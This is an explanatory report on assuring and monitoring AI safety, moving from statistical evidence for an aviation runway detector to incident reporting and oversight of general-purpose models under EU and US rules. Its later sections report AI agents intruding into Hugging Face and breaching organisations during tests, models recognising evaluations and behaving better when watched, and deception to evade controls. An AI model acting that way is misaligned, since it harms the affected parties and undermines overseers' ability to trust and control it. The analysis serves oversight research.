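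After each retraining, the manufacturer also has to start accumulating service experience again, unless it can show that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Showing this would itself require evidence gathered before approval, so the manufacturer would need new evidence for every update.

### How far can anyone trust the evidence gathered before approval?

The evidence gathered before approval can be wrong too, and the Boeing 737 MAX is a well-known example. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how much this matters. Let q_L be the failure probability that the manufacturer claims, p_L the probability that the claim is true, and q_H the worst plausible failure probability if it is false. The probability of an accident on the next flight is then at most

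p_L × q_L + (1 − p_L) × q_H.

Suppose the claim is 1 in a billion, the assessor is 99% sure of it, and the worst case is 1 in 1,000. The result is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times worse than the claim. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so improving the claim to 1 in a trillion would barely change the result.

Accident-free operation reduces the worst-case estimate because it makes the worst case less believable, but the reduction is slow. If the assessor is 80% sure of a claim of 1 in 100,000, the worst-case estimate falls to 1 in 10,000 only after about 1,000 accident-free missions.

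The best argument for service experience as a supplement comes from Strigini (2025), who told a workshop that safe operation without surprises, under strict monitoring, rightly reassures people about a type of system. He also suggested that developers prepare a backup claim that would hold even if their main claim were false. In his example, the developer is 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10 million, but it could be as high as 1 in 100 if that claim is false, so the overall estimate is about 1 in 1,000. If the developer could also show that the probability would be at most 1 in 10,000 in that case, the estimate would drop to about 1 in 100,000. For the runway detector, a backup claim might rest on an independent check against satellite navigation.

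Regulators differ on whether they require statistical evidence of reliability. According to Bishop and colleagues (2022), Western aviation authorities ask for evidence of good development practice but do not require a statistical demonstration that software is reliable enough. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for both high-quality development and independent confirmation, which includes statistical testing. Bishop and colleagues find the nuclear approach more realistic, but it has usually applied to systems with other layers of protection, so no single system needed an extremely low failure rate.

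### Staged release and bootstrapping

A manufacturer can limit the harm from a wrong claim by starting with a small fleet and enlarging it as evidence accumulates. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) interprets aircraft certification this way. Flight tests might amount to 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million. The tests cannot support confidence in the design over its whole life, but they may support enough confidence to fly a few aircraft for the first six months. Experience from those months then supports flying a larger fleet for the next six.

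Bishop and colleagues (2022) call this confidence bootstrapping and calculate how far each step can go. In the simplest version, the assessor starts with some probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. If there is such a fault, the method assumes the least favourable failure rate, which is low enough for the system to have survived so far by luck but high enough to pose a risk in the next period.

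Take an assessor who is 92% sure at the start. The least favourable faulty system has about a 70% chance of surviving the first period. After a clean record, the probability of a fault falls from 8% to

0.08 × 0.7 / (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.7) = 5.7%.

A system with that fault would have only a 17% chance of operating for another five periods of the same length without an accident. The risk of an accident in those five periods is therefore about 5.7% × 83%, or just under 5%. If a fleet of fixed size operated safely for one year, the assessor would have 95% confidence that it would have no accident in the next five years.

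The table gives some of the other combinations that Bishop and colleagues calculated.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Initial confidence needed for 90% confidence of no accident | Initial confidence needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.9% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 72% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% |

The bottom row shows that a clean record adds almost nothing if the assessor wants to look a hundred times further ahead, so nearly all of the confidence has to exist beforehand. The top row shows that with almost no initial evidence, an operator could extend its record by only 4% at a time, and each step could carry up to a 10% risk of an accident. Bootstrapping therefore reduces how much evidence the manufacturer needs before each step, but the manufacturer still needs evidence before approval.

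A growing fleet uses up the permitted operation faster. If vehicles join at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so

future time = (√(k + 1) − 1) × past time,

where k is the multiple in the first column. With k = 5, one year of safe operation supports only about 1.45 more years. If the manufacturer doubles its production after five years, the period drops from 7.2 years to 5.8.

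Nobody would claim that the learned parts of a car are free of faults, so Bishop and colleagues offer an approximation for early testing, in which an assessor is 80% sure that the car has at most one accident in 100 million km. In their example, one car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. After those 13 vehicle-months, the assessor could be 90% confident of no accident in the next 39, which is about four months for nine cars. The approximation holds for roughly the first 100 vehicle-months at 10,000 km a month.

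After that, the method becomes less suitable, because even a fleet of acceptably safe cars will have an accident if it drives far enough. At a rate of one accident per 100 million km, the fleet has an even chance of an accident within about 70 million km. In this version of the method, a single accident removes all confidence. Repairing the fault may not restore that confidence, because changes to a learned system could make its failure rate go up and down without lasting improvement.

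### Silent operation

A manufacturer can also install the detector and record its output without showing it to the pilot. This tests the detector in real weather and at real airports, including in cases nobody imagined, and its errors endanger no one. The live test of Google's mammography system worked this way.

Running the component silently is the best answer to the objection that people are exposed before the evidence exists. It also keeps pilots' corrections from hiding errors, because the manufacturer can compare every box the component produces with the aircraft's position from satellite navigation. At 200 landings a day, the fleet would need five months to make the 30,000 error-free landings that support a limit of 1 error in 10,000. A retrained version could run silently beside the approved one and build its own record before replacing it.

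Silent operation cannot show what happens when pilots follow the guidance. The pilot flies the usual path, so the detector never receives the unusual views that would result from following its errors. Silent operation also cannot show whether pilots would come to rely on the detector too much. The manufacturer would still need simulator sessions or a small staged release to examine these effects.

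An approval authority could treat landings in which the detector runs silently as evidence gathered before approval, because the detector has no effect on the flight. For this purpose, testing and service experience differ little.

### Starting with less critical uses

The FAA and EASA intend to begin with less critical functions and use the experience gained there when they consider more critical ones. The FAA also sees experimental aircraft and small drones as places to gain experience. The case for this approach is that early mistakes do little damage, and that demanding airline-level proof for every minor function would prevent anyone from gaining experience.

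A good service record at a low level is poor evidence that a component is fit for a higher level. Mutuel and colleagues calculate that the minimum for level C, 100,000 service hours, is only 1% of the minimum for level B.

Service experience is more useful for judging the assurance method. Suppose regulators approve 20 learned components for minor functions, and four prove much worse in service than their manufacturers claimed. The regulators could then roughly estimate how often such claims are false, about one in five, and how bad the failures are. These are p_L and q_H in the formula above, and Bishop and colleagues (2024) recommend studying them. The estimate requires someone to measure the errors instead of waiting for crews to report them.

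### One failure against years without one

Supporting a safety claim with service experience instead of its original evidence takes far more operating hours than refuting the claim. Suppose a manufacturer claims 1 catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a critic believes the rate is 1 per 10 million, and the fleet flies 3 million hours a year.

- If there is no failure, the record is about 1.35 times as likely under the manufacturer's claim as under the critic's. This is weak support, and an assessor who already had good reason to believe the claim can add it to the other evidence.
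- If there is one failure, the record is about 74 times as likely under the critic's figure. The manufacturer would need between 14 and 15 further years without a failure to cancel that out.

One failure is a good reason to stop and investigate, although it does not disprove the claim, since there is a 0.3% chance of it even if the claim is true. Bishop and colleagues (2022) make the same point about a car that is supposed to have less than one serious accident in 100 million km and has one in its first 100,000.

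Service experience can support a claim as well as refute it when the errors are common enough to count. If the manufacturer claims that the detector misplaces its box on at most 1 landing in 1,000, three months of landings with ground truth can support that claim or show that the error rate is twice as high. For a frozen model at the same airports, such a record could reasonably replace the original test score, but not the evidence that the detector's rarest errors will not cause a crash.

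## Would this kind of monitoring work for general-purpose AI models?

A manufacturer can count a runway detector's errors per landing because the detector has one task and each landing has one correct answer. People use the same general-purpose AI model to answer medical questions, write software and draft contracts. They also run it as an agent, which carries out long tasks by itself using websites and other programs. EASA's draft guidance covers large language models, the models behind chatbots, but only in systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the concept paper.

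### Rules for the most capable models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines this as risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale, and affects the EU market through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society. Developers must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*).

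Article 55 contains no equivalent of the monitoring plan that Article 72 requires for high-risk systems. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) adds one. Companies that sign it promise to monitor their models after release, so that they notice if a risk has become unacceptable. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed but Meta has not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

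Some US states require incident reports. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Most of the incidents on California's list count only if they cause death, injury or a catastrophe, but a model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if it does so in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

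| Element of monitoring | Aircraft, cars and medical devices | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 72 hours for an unsafe condition in EU aviation | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Authority to restrict use | Airworthiness directives, recalls | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| Change control | Approval of major changes, or a PCCP | A new risk assessment before release, if the developer judges that the change matters |
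| Recording | Flight data, event logs, sometimes images | The developer's server logs, within privacy limits |
| Baseline metric | An error rate, sometimes with a threshold | Tiers of capability, with no agreed error rate |
| Operational design domain | Conditions fixed at approval | None |

### How long do incidents take to surface?

Incident reporting is the easiest part to apply to general-purpose models, because a report describes one event and needs no error rate. Under the Code of Practice, a developer has the same deadlines as under Article 73 (two, ten or 15 days, depending on the harm) and a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is over, and keeps the documentation for at least five years. The written deadlines are shorter than the 30 days that US medical device manufacturers usually have.

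The deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. Several incidents in 2026 give a rough idea of how late that can be. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) describes how agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German site for software developers. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) covers an incident involving RubyGems, a software registry.

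The other two cases arose in the companies' own tests. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began on 9 July. OpenAI (August 2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reports the Anthropic cases in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

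| Affected party | When it happened | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DseWiki | 11 May to 2 July | Outside researchers published it by 7 September | Up to 119 days from the start |
| RubyGems | May | Outside researchers published it on 11 September | 103 to 133 days |
| Hugging Face | From 9 July | The victim disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 7 days to disclosure, 11 to the source |
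| Three organisations | From April | Anthropic reviewed its past test runs and published the result on 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |

The delay was shortest in the incident that the victim noticed. On DseWiki, a public website, the researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents over seven weeks, and more than two months could have passed between the last edit and the first published account. OpenAI may have known before the public did. It has said that its agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents tried to exploit security flaws. The list leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet, so typical delays could be longer.

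The Anthropic review is the most encouraging case. According to Hardwareluxx, Anthropic checked more than 140,000 evaluation runs and found three incidents, or about 1 in 47,000. If the runs were independent and the review missed nothing, the upper limit on the incident rate is about 1 in 18,000. Anthropic could calculate a rate because it had kept the records and could count each run as one trial.

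### Which incidents must a developer report?

According to Euractiv, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office but had filed no formal report about RubyGems by 18 September. Accounts of DseWiki differ. Euractiv lists it as unreported, but a Commission spokesman quoted by ABC Color on 7 September confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report. He did not say when, so it may have arrived only after the researchers published their findings.

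The Act does not make clear how severe an incident has to be before it must be reported. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

A prototype aircraft needs a permit to fly, but developers can use a new AI model internally for months before release without approval. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a product goes on the market, unless it takes place in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore consider the Act inapplicable to incidents in internal tests. A Commission official said it does apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The Code of Practice avoids this problem for companies that sign it, because its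 reporting duty covers development as well as sale. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### Who can stop a model?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, require measures against a risk, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the Commission, describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the preferred first step, with these powers held in reserve.

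On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some covered how developers monitor models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A developer that refuses to answer risks a fine of up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Christoph warns that the unit overseeing these models is small, and cites a recommendation to expand it to at least 160 people by 2030.

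Withdrawing a model that runs on the developer's own servers is easier than recalling cars, because the developer can switch it off for every user within minutes. But if the developer has published the parameters for download, thousands of copies may be running on other people's computers, and ordering the developer to withdraw the model would not stop them. The Code of Practice lists initially withholding the parameters as one possible safeguard.

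A complete withdrawal would also disrupt many users, which may discourage its use. If a chatbot gives dangerous help to a few hundred people, switching it off also takes it away from millions of others. An airworthiness directive can be narrower, forbidding use of the runway detector in haze but allowing it on clear days. The Code of Practice also mentions a narrower option, changing licences or usage restrictions. For example, a developer could stop offering a model as an agent but keep the chatbot.

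### Frequent changes to the model

Version records also transfer fairly well to general-purpose models. A developer that signs the Code of Practice gives the AI Office a report on each model, including its versions and how their risks differ. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. If the reason is a deliberate change, it must finish a full risk assessment before releasing that change. It must also generally update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

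The code can require an update when a model gets additional tools or more computing power for each answer, as well as when it is retrained. This is sensible, because a model that could only write text last month may now send emails even though its parameters have not changed. A checksum of the parameters would identify a version of the runway detector, but it would not show this difference. As in aviation, however, the company itself decides whether the change matters enough to require an update.

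Even with records, each version has little time to build up evidence. Suppose a version stays in use for 60 days and reviewers check 1,000 random conversations a day without finding a serious failure. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is then about 1 in 20,000 conversations. If the model handles 100 million conversations a day, that limit would still allow 5,000 serious failures a day.

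### No operational design domain

Engineers cannot trace a network's output back to a written requirement. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains that in aviation, EASA therefore treats the ODD, which marks where a product may operate, as a "proxy" for that tracing. Engineers show that an output occurred inside the declared conditions. They cannot trace a general-purpose model's output either, and it has no declared conditions to use instead.

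As the nearest substitute, the Code of Practice requires each developer to list the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for accepting the risks would fail. This list resembles the claims in a safety case, and the conditions in a good list would be worth monitoring. But a developer can only list conditions that somebody has thought of, and a general-purpose model has a far wider range of uses than a camera pointed at a runway.

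Company rules against certain uses are not an ODD either, because users may break them on purpose. A pilot who lands at dusk with a daylight-only detector has usually misjudged the light, whereas someone who asks a chatbot to help with a crime will rephrase the request until it works.

Such users also make measured failure rates unreliable. Suppose a model wrongly complies with 1 in 100,000 prohibited requests, and the developer has confirmed the figure on a large sample. One user then finds a wording that works half the time and posts it online. Among those who copy it, the failure rate is 1 in 2, although the model has not changed. The original figure was correct only for requests from people who did not know that wording. An attacker could do something similar to a runway detector, but attacks on aircraft are rare, and people try to defeat chatbots' safeguards every day.

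### What should anyone count?

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held three workshops on monitoring AI after release, with about 200 outside experts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the experts' comments with a review of 87 papers. It found no trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods, and reports calls for performance baselines and for thresholds that would trigger a review or correction. It also found a lack of ground truth, which is a problem for a model that people ask for advice, opinions and stories, because these requests often have no single correct answer.

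The Code of Practice uses capability tiers as its benchmark. A tier might describe a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws without help. It is a kind of threshold, since developers can test whether a model has crossed it, and crossing it calls for stronger safeguards. But a tier describes what a model could do and does not measure how often the model causes harm, so field data cannot confirm or refute it the way three months of landings could test the runway detector's error rate.

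A rate also needs a unit of exposure, and for these models there is no agreed equivalent of the landing or the mile. With invented figures, suppose a model is involved in 100 serious incidents one year and 180 the next:

| | First year | Second year | Change in incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 180 | |
| Conversations | 1 billion | 3 billion | 40% lower per conversation |
| Users | 100 million | 120 million | 50% higher per user |

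The developer could report that the model had become safer while a critic reported the opposite, and both calculations would be correct. Agents complicate the comparison further because one task may last all night and involve thousands of actions.

Some harms never appear as incidents. Rao and colleagues cite Paeth and colleagues, who ask how to record harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any one of them. If a model gave everyone slightly worse financial advice, no single user would have anything to report. A medical device's loss of accuracy can stay hidden for the same reason, but a hospital can at least compare the device with its radiologists.

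### Models that recognise a test

A frozen runway detector produces the same output for the same image, whether the image comes from a test set or from a landing. Rao and colleagues report that some general-purpose models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. This possibility undermines evidence of generalisation more directly than distribution shift does. Even if a developer matched the topics and wording of its test questions to those of real users, the score could still be misleading, because the model might respond to some other sign that the conversation is a test.

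As in shift detection, the developer can train a simple classifier to tell test conversations from real ones. If the classifier succeeds, the model may be able to tell them apart too, and the tests need to be more realistic. If it fails, that is weaker evidence that the model can't tell them apart, because a large model could detect differences that a simple classifier misses.

The Code of Practice also gives outside evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where available, to its chain of thought, the working text that it produces before an answer. Baker and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, expect that developers may have to accept slightly weaker or more expensive models to keep chains of thought readable and useful for monitoring.

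For the same reason, monitoring real use is more valuable for a general-purpose model than for a runway detector. It is also harder if the model behaves better when it detects that it is being monitored, so companies cannot rely on the model to cooperate and need logs that it cannot alter.

### Reading what people write

Developers can store conversations with hosted models, since text takes up little space and every conversation passes through their servers. Privacy limits this recording, because conversations are more sensitive than images of a runway. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers. Some business customers also have contracts that prevent the developer from sharing logs.

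One response is Anthropic's Clio tool, which shows patterns across many conversations without exposing individual ones. Tamkin and colleagues, who described the tool, acknowledge that it involves a trade-off between privacy and detail and cannot definitively establish what a user intended. For example, a rise in questions about poisons might come from criminals or from fans of a popular detective series. Someone would have to read some of the conversations to find out which.

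Developers could reduce the intrusion by combining random samples with automatic triggers, as is done with aircraft recordings. A program would flag suspicious conversations, and authorised reviewers would read those and a small random share of the rest. The random share would include messages from people who have done nothing suspicious, and users may accept this less readily than pilots accept flight recorders.

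The developer may not hold the records. In an index of developers' transparency cited by Rao and colleagues, Bommasani and colleagues found that when another company builds a product on a model, the developer often does not know how people use it unless that company shares the information. The developer also receives nothing from copies downloaded to private computers.

### Proposals for closing the gaps

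One proposal is to give each agent an identifier, so that the owner of an affected website can tell who is responsible. Chan and colleagues have studied such identifiers, and South and colleagues suggest extending OAuth 2.0, a common protocol for granting access to online accounts, to give agents their own credentials. An identifier might have saved most of the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery that the agents were its own. It would have helped less with DseWiki, where the agents already identified themselves as OpenAI's, but someone needed to look at the site and have somewhere to report what they found.

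Longpre and colleagues note that no central body receives reports. The existing public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, according to Agarwal and Nene, so their totals are hard to compare. A shared definition of an incident would fix that with little effort. Reports would be even more useful if each included the date of the event, the date the developer learned of it and the model version. Regulators could then measure delays like those in the table above for every company.

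Developers have also made voluntary commitments. In September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster, according to Euractiv. ANI reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) that Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company and that OpenAI pledged to do the same. These evaluators could check how models are used internally before release, which outsiders rarely see. There is no published record yet of how either commitment has been carried out, and companies can withdraw them.

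The proposal closest to certification is to approve particular applications of a general model rather than the model itself. Suppose an airline uses a language model to sort 50,000 defect reports a year, of which 5,000 are urgent. The ODD is written reports about listed aircraft types, and mechanics' later findings supply the ground truth. If the model starts to miss 4% of urgent reports instead of 2%, Wald's test with a 0.1% false-alarm limit would detect the change after roughly 900 urgent reports, or about two months. The airline would need a contract that keeps the model version fixed, because replacing the model without notice would invalidate the baseline.

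This arrangement monitors only the airline's use. It would have revealed nothing about the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI was running those agents itself in an internal test.
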